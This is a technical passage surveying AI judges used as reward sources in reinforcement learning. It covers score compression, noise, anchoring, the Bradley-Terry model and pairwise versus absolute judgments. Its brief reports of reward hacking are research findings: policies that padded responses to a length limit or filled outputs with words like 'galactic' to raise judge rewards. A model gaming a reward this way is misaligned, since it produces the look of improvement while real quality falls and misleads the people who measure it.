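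A criterion that every response in the group meets also has no effect on the advantages, however large its weight. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, object that fixed weights reflect how much a criterion should count but not how well it separates the current responses. They estimate this separation with item response theory, a method from educational testing. Averaged over four datasets, their policy scored 1.7 points higher than one trained with ordinary GRPO.

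The judge can also grade each criterion on a scale instead of marking it true or false. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* reports that grades from 0 to 10 reduced the share of tied responses within groups in all eight settings tested. Policies trained with grades did better in 10 of 16 comparisons, and in seven of eight with the stronger judge. The largest gain was 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the largest loss was 0.011. However, when the stronger judge used grades, its verdicts matched those of a panel of larger models less often. Finer distinctions can therefore help training even if individual judgments become slightly less accurate.

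### Level, ties and cost

An absolute score shows how highly the judge rates a response, as well as how the response ranks against others. If a policy's average score rises from 0.5 to 0.6 during training, the judge rates its responses as better than before. A win rate among the policy's own responses cannot show this, because it always averages one half. Absolute scores can also show which prompts the policy handles badly. To make scores comparable, *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) divides each total by the number of points available. A score of 0.6 may still mean different things under a strict rubric and a lenient one, and comparisons over time require the same judge model and instructions.

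Absolute scoring also allows ties. Two equally good responses can receive the same score, so training favors neither, whereas a judge that must pick a winner has to choose one even when they are equally good. However, a tie may only mean that the judge could not tell the responses apart. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score responses from 0 to 100 and found that 67% of pairs tied, compared with 16% under the reference scores.

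Scoring a group of 16 responses takes at least 16 calls, one per response, which is far fewer than comparing every pair. Even so, *Rubric-Grounded RL* reports that judging takes most of the time in each training step. The advantage over comparison disappears if the judge assesses each criterion in a separate call, as in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026). With 12 criteria, the group of 16 would need 192 calls. Yazdani and colleagues halved the number of criteria judged by selecting the most informative ones, and their policy stayed within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with the full rubric.

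### Score compression

Many AI judges use only a small part of the scale, which researchers call score compression. Their scores often cluster near the top, whereas human judges tend to place their early scores in the middle. Girrbach and colleagues found that two of the larger judges they tested gave average scores between 7 and 8 out of 10 even to responses that the dataset marked as worse. The better responses scored only slightly higher. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that most responses look strong when the judge has nothing to compare them with. *QUEST* (2026) likewise reports rubric scores of about 1, the maximum, in roughly half of cases.

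A finer scale helps somewhat by reducing ties. When Llama-3.3-70B scored from 1 to 5, it gave the preferred response a higher score in 50.1% of pairs, an equal score in 42.5% and a lower score in 7.4%. With a scale from 1 to 10, the figures were 61.2%, 27.1% and 11.7%. Ties fell by about 15 percentage points, with correct rankings rising by about 11 points and incorrect ones by about 4. But judges don't always use every value available. GPT-5 used only about 20 different values on Landesberg's scale from 0 to 100.

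How much scores are compressed depends on the judge and the task. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) found that when models scored solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10, two Qwen models clustered their scores near 10, while two GPT-OSS models used most of the range. In *JudgeSense* (2026), 13 of 25 judges used all five points of a coherence scale and the other 12 used four. These judges made finer distinctions than good or bad, though their scores could still have clustered around a few points.

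### Judge noise and repeated scoring

Compression does the most harm when the remaining differences are no larger than the judge's random variation. Suppose one response deserves a score 0.02 higher than another on a scale from 0 to 1, and each score has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.03. The noise in the difference between two independent scores is √2 times as large, or 0.042. The chance of ordering the responses correctly is therefore

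P = Φ(0.02 / 0.042) = Φ(0.47) ≈ 68%

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. Averaging nine scores for each response divides the noise by three, which raises the chance to Φ(1.41), or about 92%. Reaching 99% would take 25 scores each.

Lail and Markham measured the benefit of averaging a judge's scores on RewardBench 2, where the judge scores four responses and must give the best one the highest score. GPT-5.4 was correct in 71.7% of cases with one score per response and in 81.5% with the mean of eight. The share of cases with a tie for first place fell from 20.4% to 4.5%. Ties counted as errors, so part of the gain came from breaking them. Averaging three scores gave about 70% of the improvement from averaging eight.

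Setting the temperature to zero, which is meant to make a model always choose its most likely output, did not remove the noise. Averaging eight scores at that setting still raised accuracy from 72.5% to 77.1%. Lail and Markham think small differences in the hardware's arithmetic are the likely cause. But averaging helps only if the scores vary, so it cannot separate two responses if a judge gives both an 8 on every call.

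To find out whether a reward contains enough signal for training, developers can score the same responses several times. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, describe how they did this while training a language model for the information company Thomson Reuters. Variation among repeated scores of the same response is judge noise. Variation among single scores of different responses to a prompt contains this noise plus the stable differences between them. Subtracting one from the other gives a signal-to-noise ratio:

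SNR² = σ²_responses / σ²_judge = σ²_total / σ²_judge − 1

σ²_responses is the variance of the responses' expected scores, σ²_judge is the variance from re-scoring the same response, and σ²_total is their sum. If σ²_total is 0.0018 and σ²_judge is 0.0009, the ratio of σ²_responses to σ²_judge is 1 and half of the total variance is noise. If quality and noise are normally distributed, the judge would order 75% of random pairs correctly.

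Chen, Parker and colleagues found that the ratio helped predict whether a reward would improve during training, and they used it to reject unreliable judge setups before a run. A high ratio does not show that the judge is right, because a judge that always prefers longer responses would also have one. So they also compared the judge's scores with those of human experts.

The noise in a judge's scores can vary between responses. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) examines judges that must balance the interests of several people. Some of the noise arises because the judge changes how much weight it gives each person from one call to the next. This matters most for responses that please one person and disappoint another. *ArenaRL* (2026) argues that noise becomes a bigger problem as a policy improves, because the real differences between responses shrink while the noise remains.

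### Anchoring by an earlier score

Even a judge without memory can see an earlier score if the prompt contains one. This can happen in systems that keep a record of previous attempts while revising a text until a judge accepts it. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a record affects the next score.

They used 20 texts written by a language model, five each for summarization, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. Eight judges scored the texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the threshold for acceptance. One version of the prompt contained only the task, the text and the rubric. Another also described the text as a revision, and a third added an attempt number and an earlier score drawn at random from 0 to 3.99. They used four temperature settings and made 100 calls for each combination of judge, text, prompt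 version and temperature. Of the 192,000 calls, 185,271 returned valid scores.

Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores on average when the prompt included an earlier score, even though the texts were the same. For each of the seven, the 95% confidence interval for the change was entirely below zero. The table compares the prompt that included an earlier score with the prompt that had no added information.

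| Judge | Change in score | 95% interval | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
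| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to +0.038 | +4.2 |

The average drop was 0.05 points for code reviews but about 0.3 for the other three kinds of text. The intervals reflect differences between the 20 texts, so Claude-4.5-Sonnet's wide interval means that the change in its scores varied greatly from text to text.

In human anchoring, a higher number usually leads to a higher estimate. On one creative-writing text, GPT-4.1's scores followed a pattern more like a threshold. They averaged 5.00 with the plain prompt, 4.80 when the prompt called the text a revision, and 4.36 when it also included an earlier score. The judge's probability of writing a 5 fell from 93% to almost zero, and it made hardly any difference whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. Llama-3.2-3B showed a weaker version of this pattern, and two larger Llama models showed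 little or no effect. GPT-4.1 did not show the pattern on a summarization text, where its score rose by about 0.27 points for each additional point in the earlier score.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of the earlier score, because the third version of the prompt also added the attempt number. All the earlier scores were below the acceptance threshold, so the judges may have reacted to a sign of rejection. The experiment did not test whether a high earlier score would raise the new one. The prompt also did not disclose that the scores were random, and a real earlier score could be useful evidence. But a system that relies on independent judgments loses that independence whether the earlier score is random or real.

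Kapetanovic and colleagues tested two added instructions with GPT-4.1 on the summarization text. With the ordinary prompt, the earlier score lowered the judge's average score by 0.43 points. The drop was 0.63 points when the judge had to reason through each criterion first, and 0.46 when the prompt warned it to ignore the earlier score. With the warning, the size of the earlier score no longer mattered, but the judge's score still fell whenever an earlier score was present.

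They also tested GPT-4.1 on 441 messaging campaigns that people had sorted into three categories. An older model had misclassified 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it saw only the campaign and 11.3% when it also saw the wrong label. Showing it a randomly chosen wrong label for the other 219 lowered its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. It switched to the wrong label on 17 of the 167 campaigns it had classified correctly without seeing a label. The warning helped on this task, and accuracy was 74.4% with or without the label. A warning therefore doesn't work for every task, but leaving the earlier judgment out of the prompt avoids the problem.

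The judge's own writing may also anchor its verdict. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* compared judges that criticized a response before giving a verdict, afterwards, or not at all. In 12 of 16 settings, policies did best when the verdict came first, and the advantage was clearest with the weaker judge. This may be because a mistaken criticism skews the verdict that follows it.

### Rubric order, score labels and scored examples

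Changing a judge's prompt can alter its scores even when the instructions still mean the same thing. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, changed the prompts of five judges on four benchmarks. When the rubric described the scores from 5 down to 1 instead of from 1 up to 5, 20% to 24% of GPT-4o's scores changed, as did 32% to 46% of the smaller Qwen3-8B's. Replacing the numbers with letter grades changed 18% to 20% of GPT-4o's scores, and replacing them with Roman numerals changed 16% to 23%. The average change across all of GPT-4o's scores was at most 0.3 points in these tests.

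These percentages probably overstate the effect of the wording. Li and colleagues set the temperature to zero, but Lail and Markham's results show that a judge can still vary at that setting, so some scores might have changed under an identical prompt. The new scores were also not consistently worse, since GPT-4o's scores agreed slightly more with human ratings on two benchmarks when the rubric ran from 5 to 1.

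Adding a scored reference answer had a larger effect. When the reference had a score between 1 and 4, three judges gave scores closer to that score. With a full-mark reference, GPT-4o changed about 46% of its scores, but its agreement with human ratings improved on the two benchmarks that had them. A full-mark answer shows the judge what a top score requires, but the judge seems to take a mediocre answer's score as a hint about which score to give.

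Developers can also deliberately show the judge a scored example to make its scores more consistent, much as previewing the best and worst performances helped handball coaches use extreme grades. Lail and Markham showed the judge a response to a different prompt, together with its score. When the judge scored each response once, a poor example raised accuracy from 71.7% to 73.8% and a good one raised it to 72.4%, differences small enough to be due to chance. A good example from another category worked equally well, which suggests that any benefit comes from seeing how the scale works rather than learning about the task. When the judge scored each response eight times, the poor example barely changed accuracy, from 81.5% to 81.7%.

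### Errors that cancel within a group

How much an error matters for training depends on whether it affects every response to a prompt equally. The score of response i can be written as

s_i = q_i + a + d_i + e_i

where q_i is its true quality, a is an error shared by the whole group, d_i is a systematic error specific to the response and e_i is random noise. Subtracting the group mean gives

s_i − s̄ = (q_i − q̄) + (d_i − d̄) + (e_i − ē)

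The shared error a cancels out, as the judge's general strictness did with the four condolence letters. The effect of a reversed rubric or an earlier score in the prompt also cancels out if it shifts all the scores in the group equally. Kapetanovic and colleagues used only one text per task, so their data do not show how often this happens. If each response came with its own earlier score, the errors would probably differ and affect the advantages.

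A shared error can still hide differences between responses near the end of the scale. Suppose three responses deserve 8, 9 and 10, and the judge scores each one a point too high. The scores become 9, 10 and 10 because the scale stops at 10, so they no longer distinguish the best two responses. If every response gets the maximum, the scores don't show which is better. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) makes this point about a reward that multiplies a judge's score by the chance that the response leads to a correct solution. When the judge gives every response the same score, only the chance of a correct solution affects the ranking.

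Tests of judges often mix shared and response-specific errors. In Landesberg's data, 74% of the variance in the judge's scores lay between prompts, which subtraction removes, and the rest lay between responses to the same prompt. The scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 within prompts. Using the judge to pick the best of four responses gave 21% of the possible improvement over a random choice. A judge can thus look fairly accurate mainly because its scores reflect which prompts tend to produce good responses. Landesberg did not train a policy, but GRPO depends on the same differences within prompts.

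Differences in strictness between judges should therefore matter little after normalization. Liu, Harrington and colleagues nevertheless obtained different policies from five judges that used the same rubric. The policies scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on HealthBench, compared with 0.257 before training. Any difference beyond random variation between runs must have come from how the judges rated responses relative to each other. At least one judge, gpt-oss-120b, appears to have wrongly favored long responses. After training with it, 97% of the policy's responses reached a limit of 4,000 characters, compared with 4% before training.

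## Pairwise comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model

In a pairwise comparison, the judge directly assesses the difference between two responses to the same prompt. Only such differences affect training when the algorithm subtracts the group's mean score. Developers usually convert the verdicts into a score for each response with the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

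### From verdicts to strengths

The model gives every response a strength, s. Suppose that a judge's impression of a response is its strength plus some random noise, and that the judge picks the response that makes the better impression. Response A then beats response B if

s_A + noise_A > s_B + noise_B

or, rearranged, if noise_B − noise_A < s_A − s_B. If the difference between the two noise terms follows the logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one, the chance of this is

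P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

where σ is the logistic function. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the model in this way. The gap in strength is the logarithm of the odds that A wins. With no gap, A wins 50% of the time. With a gap of 1 it wins 73% of the time, and with a gap of 2, 88%.

A reward model, like the preference model in *Constitutional AI*, is a neural network that learns to output such a strength, r(x, y), for any response y to a prompt x. Its training data are pairs in which someone has marked a winner, y⁺, and a loser, y⁻. Training minimizes the loss

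L = − Σ log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

which makes the recorded verdicts as probable as possible. Each pair pushes the two scores apart with a force of 1 − σ(gap). If the network already gives the winner a 98% chance, the force is only 0.02. If it gives the winner a 5% chance, the force is 0.95, so surprising verdicts change the network most.

If A wins 73 of 100 comparisons with B, the loss is lowest when the gap between their scores is about 1. The gap therefore measures how reliably judges choose A, not how much better A is. If two condolence letters differ only in a typing error and nearly every judge prefers the correct one, the fitted gap will be large. If A wins every time, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap minimizes it.

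The Bradley-Terry model has no outcome for a tie, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out. A common workaround is to count a tie as half a win for each side. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) did this when using a language model's comparisons to rank research proposals.

### What the strengths leave undetermined

Adding the same number to every strength doesn't change any of the probabilities. Strengths of 2 and 1 give the stronger response a 73% chance of being preferred, and so do strengths of 102 and 101. The zero point is therefore a convention. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026), for example, requires the strengths to add up to zero.

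In a reward model, this freedom exists separately for every prompt, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. The network's scores for each prompt have some overall level, but the loss does not determine it, so a condolence letter that scores 3 is not necessarily better than a recipe that scores 1. This does not affect GRPO, because subtracting the group mean removes the level. It is a problem if developers use the scores to find prompts that the policy handles badly, or to discard all responses below a fixed score.

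Large gaps are also hard to measure. Widening a gap from 0 to 1 raises the stronger response's chance from 50% to 73%, but widening it from 3 to 4 raises the chance only from 95% to 98%. After n comparisons of the same pair, the standard error of the estimated gap is roughly

1 / √( n · p · (1 − p) )

where p is the stronger response's chance of winning. With 100 comparisons, the standard error is 0.20 for equal responses, 0.47 at a gap of 3 and 0.75 at a gap of 4. Comparisons with responses of intermediate quality can narrow this uncertainty, but only if the strengths add up as the model assumes.

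The fitted strengths cannot represent cycles of preference. Suppose response A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. A 70% chance of winning corresponds to a gap in strength of 0.85, so A would have to be 0.85 above B, B 0.85 above C, and C 0.85 above A. No three numbers satisfy this, because the gaps around a cycle must add up to zero. The best fit gives all three responses the same strength and predicts 50% for every pair, as it would if judges could not tell the responses apart.

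### When a single strength is justified

The classic justification for the Bradley-Terry model assumes independence from other options, meaning that the odds of choosing A over B stay the same whatever else is available. If this holds, each response has a fixed weight w, and the judge chooses A from any set with probability w_A divided by the set's total weight. For two responses, this is w_A / (w_A + w_B), which is the Bradley-Terry formula with w = e^s, where s is the response's score.

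A set of strengths can reproduce pairwise win rates exactly if and only if the log-odds add up. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A must beat C 88% of the time. Transitivity is a weaker requirement. In this example, weak stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least as often as the higher of the other two win rates, here 73%. If A beat C 80% of the time, the preferences would be strongly transitive, but no set of strengths would reproduce all three percentages.

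Near-copies can violate the condition even when the judge is sensible. Suppose a judge prefers letter A to a very different letter C 60% of the time. A′ is A with a typing error corrected, and the judge prefers it to A 95% of the time because the difference is easy to spot. The Bradley-Terry model adds the log-odds of these results, 0.41 and 2.94, and predicts that A′ beats C 97% of the time. If the judge cares little about typing errors, the actual rate might be only 61%.

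### Intransitivity in AI judges

Researchers measure intransitivity by counting circular triads, sets of three items in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) recommends the coefficient of consistency, which is 1 minus the number of circular triads divided by the largest number possible. If a judge picked winners at random, a quarter of all triads would be circular on average, and the coefficient would be about 0 for a large set of items.

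Rates of intransitivity vary widely between judges. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), the judge JEV compared all pairs among 80 responses, and 639 of the 82,160 triads (0.8%) were circular, giving a coefficient of consistency of 0.97. JEV's probabilities satisfied weak stochastic transitivity in 98% of the triples tested but strong stochastic transitivity in only 80%, so JEV was more consistent about which response was better than about how much better it was. For long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports transitivity violations in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

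*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis et al., 2025) compared answers from three models at a time. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, preferences were intransitive on 4% of prompts when the models differed clearly in quality and on 8% when all three were similar. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was between 21% and 23% regardless of which models were compared. Position bias, a tendency to favor the answer in a particular position, caused some of this intransitivity, but GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were also intransitive on some prompts where the order had not changed any of its verdicts. Having the judge reason before its verdict reduced position bias but made intransitive preferences more common.

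A few cycles do not by themselves contradict the Bradley-Terry model, because it treats each verdict as random. If three responses have strengths of 2, 1 and 0, and the judge compares each pair once, the model predicts a cycle 12.7% of the time. Cycles are evidence against the model only if they occur more often than chance would explain.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this by asking seven open-weight models to compare every pair in sets of 50 jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and atomic half-lives. They repeated each comparison, then calculated how far the choice probabilities would depart from strong transitivity if choices depended only on a single strength for each item and independent noise. The actual departures were larger, even when the prompt wording and item order stayed the same. For example,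 when asked whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred that the car hit the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model's answers come from a mixture of several rankings, each internally consistent. In many cases such a mixture predicted new choices better than a single ranking. But for some models and tasks the best mixture was essentially one ranking, so this does not explain every violation. The study also did not have models compare responses to the same prompt, and cycles may be more or less common when a judge does that.

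Like a high signal-to-noise ratio, transitivity shows only that a judge is consistent, not that it is right.

### The Borda score

A response's average win probability needs no assumption about transitivity. This average is the Borda score, after the 18th-century voting theorist Jean-Charles de Borda:

Borda(y) = average over y′ of P(y beats y′)

where y′ comes from a chosen population of responses. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) uses an average of this kind, the win rate of one policy against another, and notes that it does not require the Bradley-Terry model.

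The Borda score also explains what the Bradley-Terry model fits when its assumptions are false. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof for an idealized case, in which the win probabilities of all pairs are known and each response can have any strength. At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each strength is zero, which means that

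average over y′ of σ(s_y − s_y′) = Borda(y)

The left side rises with s_y, so a response with a higher Borda score always has a higher strength. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) applied this result to human feedback in which people disagree for reasons not recorded in the data. In practice, a reward model is trained on only a sample of pairs and must generalize, so its scores follow the Borda order only approximately.

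The Borda order can differ from the outcome of direct comparisons. Suppose A beats B and C 55% of the time each, while B beats C 90% of the time. A wins both its pairings, but its Borda score is 55% and B's is 67.5%, so the Bradley-Terry fit ranks B first. Halpern and colleagues say many developers first reduce the votes on each pair to a majority verdict. In this example, that would put A first because it wins the most pairings.

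The score also depends on which responses are in the population. In the 70% cycle, all three responses have a Borda score of 50%. If two near-identical copies of C are added, and the three versions tie with each other, B's score rises to (30 + 70 + 70 + 70) / 4 = 60%, because it beats each version 70% of the time, while A's falls to 40%. B now ranks first and A last, although no verdict has changed. If the Bradley-Terry model were true, extra copies could change the scores but not their order. Halpern and colleagues consider this sensitivity especially relevant to language models, which often produce many paraphrases of the same answer.

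### Models that allow cycles

Other models can represent cycles. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) introduced the General Preference Model, which gives each response a vector instead of a single strength. In the simplest case, the vector is a point on a circle, and the log-odds that A beats B are sin(a − b), where a and b are the angles of A and B. If A, B and C are at 240, 120 and 0 degrees, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with log-odds of sin(120°) = 0.87, or a probability of 70%. With enough dimensions, such vectors can represent any pattern of pairwise log-odds.

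Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that for any fixed number of dimensions there are cycles for which these vectors cannot also represent a response that beats every member of the cycle. Their own model adds the two components:

log-odds(A beats B) = (r_A − r_B) + cyclic term(A, B)

A response with a high enough r beats every response in a cycle, whatever the cyclic term. The network still processes each response only once, so the amount of computation grows with the number of responses rather than the number of pairs. On the RewardBench 2 benchmark, a version based on the small model Gemma-2B-it scored 1.23% higher than the baselines. The benchmark mainly tests whether a model can pick the best response, so representing cycles can help only a little.

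A model that allows cyclic preferences predicts the outcome of a comparison but does not give a response a single reward. To get one, the developer has to choose which opponents to average over. When those opponents come from the policy, cycles can affect the course of training.

### Pairwise losses when numerical scores exist

Developers sometimes train on differences even though they have a numerical score for each response. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, analyzed when this helps. They assume that the true reward has two parts:

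r(x, y) = f(x, y) + b(x)

Here f is the part that the scoring model can learn, and b is an arbitrary shift that depends only on the prompt. The shift might exist because some prompts are easier or because the source of the scores is stricter on some topics. A pointwise loss is the squared error in each score. A pairwise loss is the squared error in the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so b cancels out.

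Pointwise and pairwise losses can favor different rankings. Suppose responses A and B have scores of 9 and 8, and the learner can choose between a scoring function that predicts 2 and 1 and another that predicts 8 and 9. The pointwise loss is 49 + 49 = 98 for the first function and 1 + 1 = 2 for the second, so the learner picks the second, which ranks the responses wrongly. The pairwise loss is (1 − 1)² = 0 for the first and (−1 − 1)² = 4 for the second, so the learner picks the first, which ranks them correctly.

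For a finite set of candidate scoring functions, Lee, Kim and colleagues derive upper bounds on the error in predicted differences within a prompt. Leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, they are

pointwise: ε + (F² + F·R) / n + v / N

pairwise: F² / n + (v + F·R) / N

where n is the number of prompts, N the total number of scored responses, v the variance of the noise in the scores, F the largest value that a candidate function can take, and R the largest possible reward. The term ε is the squared error that even the best candidate makes because it cannot represent the shift. More data do not reduce it, and the pairwise bound does not contain it. The pairwise loss also divides F·R by the number of responses instead of the number of prompts. With 1,000 prompts and 16 responses each, that is 16,000 instead of 1,000.

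For linear scoring models, neither the pointwise nor the pairwise loss is always better. Differences contain little information if the responses to each prompt are nearly alike in the features that determine quality, but absolute scores still let the learner compare responses across prompts. In a simulation, the pointwise loss led to better actions when there was no shift, but the pairwise loss overtook it as the shift grew.

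Lee, Kim and colleagues also trained linear scorers on a language model's internal representations of responses to 800 prompts, using scores from three existing reward models. They measured regret, the shortfall in reward compared with the best available response. With at least 64 scored responses per prompt, training with the pairwise loss gave significantly lower regret for all three reward models. With 512, regret was 10% to 24% lower. Few datasets have so many scores per prompt, and with fewer than 64 the pairwise loss was not consistently better.

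The theory requires at least two scored responses per prompt, and the pairwise loss removes only errors that all responses to a prompt share. The results apply to squared differences, and Lee, Kim and colleagues leave open whether the results also hold for the Bradley-Terry loss. The results also don't show that a judge is more accurate when it compares responses, since the pairwise and absolute losses use the same scores.

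### Training a scalar judge from pairs

An AI judge that writes a critique and then a score can also learn from pairwise comparisons, even if its individual scores have not been labeled right or wrong. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains such a judge with reinforcement learning. For each pair, the judge scores each response four times without seeing the other response. Each score for the winner earns +1 if it is above the loser's average, and −1 otherwise. Each score for the loser earns +1 if it is below the winner's average.

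For example, if the winner's scores are 6, 7, 7 and 8 and the loser's are 5, 6, 6 and 7, the averages are 7 and 6. The winner's 6 and the loser's 7 each receive −1, and the other six scores receive +1. GRPO then makes the critiques and scores that received +1 more likely. If people marked the winner as much better, rather than just better, its scores must exceed the loser's average by more than one point to receive +1.

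Song and colleagues trained four kinds of judge from the same 32-billion-parameter model on the same 21,000 human preferences. The table gives their percent accuracy on two benchmarks for judges.

| Training method | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar score, squared error | 70.7 | 67.1 | 68.9 |
| Scalar score, Bradley-Terry loss | 74.3 | 68.9 | 71.6 |
| Written critique and score, IRPM | 79.6 | 74.6 | 77.1 |
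| Pairwise judge | 84.3 | 71.1 | 77.7 |

IRPM came within a point of the pairwise judge on average, though each clearly beat the other on one benchmark. Its advantage over the Bradley-Terry loss comes partly from the critique. In a smaller version of IRPM, removing the critique lowered the average from 74.0 to 71.6.

Training collapsed when Song and colleagues used a reward closer to the Bradley-Terry formula, giving each score its average σ(difference) against the other response's scores. A judge could always increase its reward by widening a gap that was already in the right direction, and the scores drifted towards the extremes. Comparing each score with the other group's average avoids this, because a score that passes the threshold gets no extra reward for going further.

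IRPM needs eight calls to score a group of eight responses, while the pairwise judge RRM needed 32 comparisons in the same setup. A policy trained on IRPM's scores improved from 47.9% to 54.0% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and did better than one trained with RRM. But the two judges were trained on different data, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of scoring responses separately.

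### Learned scores and live comparisons

All these methods for training scalar judges collect comparisons before the policy's training begins, and the trained judge then gives each response an absolute score. In live comparison, a judge instead compares the policy's current responses with each other. This requires more judge calls, but the verdicts do not have to be consistent with a single strength for each response.

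Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained policies for clinical counseling and creative writing on the scores of Bradley-Terry reward models (*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*). In both tasks, the reward kept rising while results on a separate benchmark eventually fell, from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37 for counseling and from 58.9 to 54.8 for writing. By the end, about 60% of the counseling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. These results show a weakness of learned scores, but they don't show that live comparison would have avoided it, because a live judge could have similar biases.

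*ReinDriveGen* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches directly, though for generated driving videos rather than text. It trained two judges of how realistic vehicles look, both built on the same image model. One examined two images together, and the other scored each image separately and learned from pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. The pairwise judge chose the better of two test images 95% of the time, compared with 91% for the other. After 200 steps of reinforcement learning, using the pairwise judge's win rates as the reward also produced more realistic vehicles than using the separate scores, but the paper bases this result on a visual comparison of examples, without a numerical measure.

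Live comparison did better in the experiment, but the separate scorer had an additional handicap. Its scores could only range from 0 to 1, so the largest possible gap was 1 and it could never predict a win with more than 73% probability. The rewards during reinforcement learning also differed, because the pairwise setup counted only wins in which the judge was at least 85% confident. The better videos could therefore come from seeing both images at once, from the wider range of rewards or from ignoring close comparisons.

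## Which judge errors each kind of judgment lets in

A judge that reads two responses side by side can notice small differences between them, including differences unrelated to quality. It can't make that comparison when it reads one response alone, so the two kinds of judgment may introduce different errors into the reward, even when the same model makes both.

### Distractors in pairs and in absolute scores

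*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested this with distractors, which are features that make a response more appealing without making it better by the criterion the judge has to apply. The distractors were an assertive tone, wordy and complex language, and flattery. The judges were four open models, two small and two large.

One experiment used existing responses to MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions. Each judge first chose between two responses, either by comparing them or by scoring each from 1 to 7. Another model then rewrote the rejected response to add a distractor, with instructions to keep the facts, figures and any errors. When the judge assessed the pair again, its preference flipped in about 35% of pairwise judgments but only 9% of absolute ones. The lowest pairwise rate for any combination of judge and distractor (25.5%) was more than twice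 the highest absolute rate (12.0%).

A second experiment used 400 prompts that each combined a question with three formatting instructions that a program can check, such as the number of paragraphs. The researchers took responses that followed all three instructions and made copies with a distractor added. The judges had to assess only the formatting, so the correct verdict was a tie between each response and its copy. Pairwise judgments were ties in 2% to 7% of cases, compared with 85% to 93% for absolute scores.

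| Judge | Flips, pairwise (%) | Flips, absolute (%) | Ties, pairwise (%) | Ties, absolute (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.8 | 9.3 | 2.4 | 84.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 37.8 | 8.8 | 3.2 | 93.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.0 | 10.2 | 6.5 | 86.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 32.3 | 8.9 | 7.3 | 88.0 |

The flips are not necessarily errors, because MT-Bench questions have no objectively correct verdict and a capable model's rewrite may improve a response in other ways. Rewriting the responses without adding a distractor would have shown how much of the 35% came from rewriting alone. The formatting experiment does not have this problem.

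### Robustness and resolution

A low flip rate is an advantage only if the judge still gives different scores to responses that differ in quality. A judge that gave every response a 5 would have a flip rate of zero, but its scores would be useless for training.

Whole-number scores make this hard to tell. Tripathi and colleagues describe calculating probability-weighted scores, but their tie rates probably refer to whole numbers, because two different texts would hardly ever have exactly the same weighted mean. Suppose a confident tone raises a judge's impression of a response by 0.3 points. If impressions are spread evenly between whole numbers, rounding hides the change in 70% of cases, and it hides real improvements of the same size just as often.

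In conditions that address part of this problem, Tripathi and colleagues had the two larger models judge a response that followed all three formatting instructions and one that broke one, two or three of them. They then added an assertive tone to the worse response. Without the tone, the judges generally identified the better response with both kinds of judgment, especially when the other broke more instructions. Adding the tone sharply reduced pairwise accuracy when the worse response broke one or two instructions, but hardly changed the accuracy of absolute scores.

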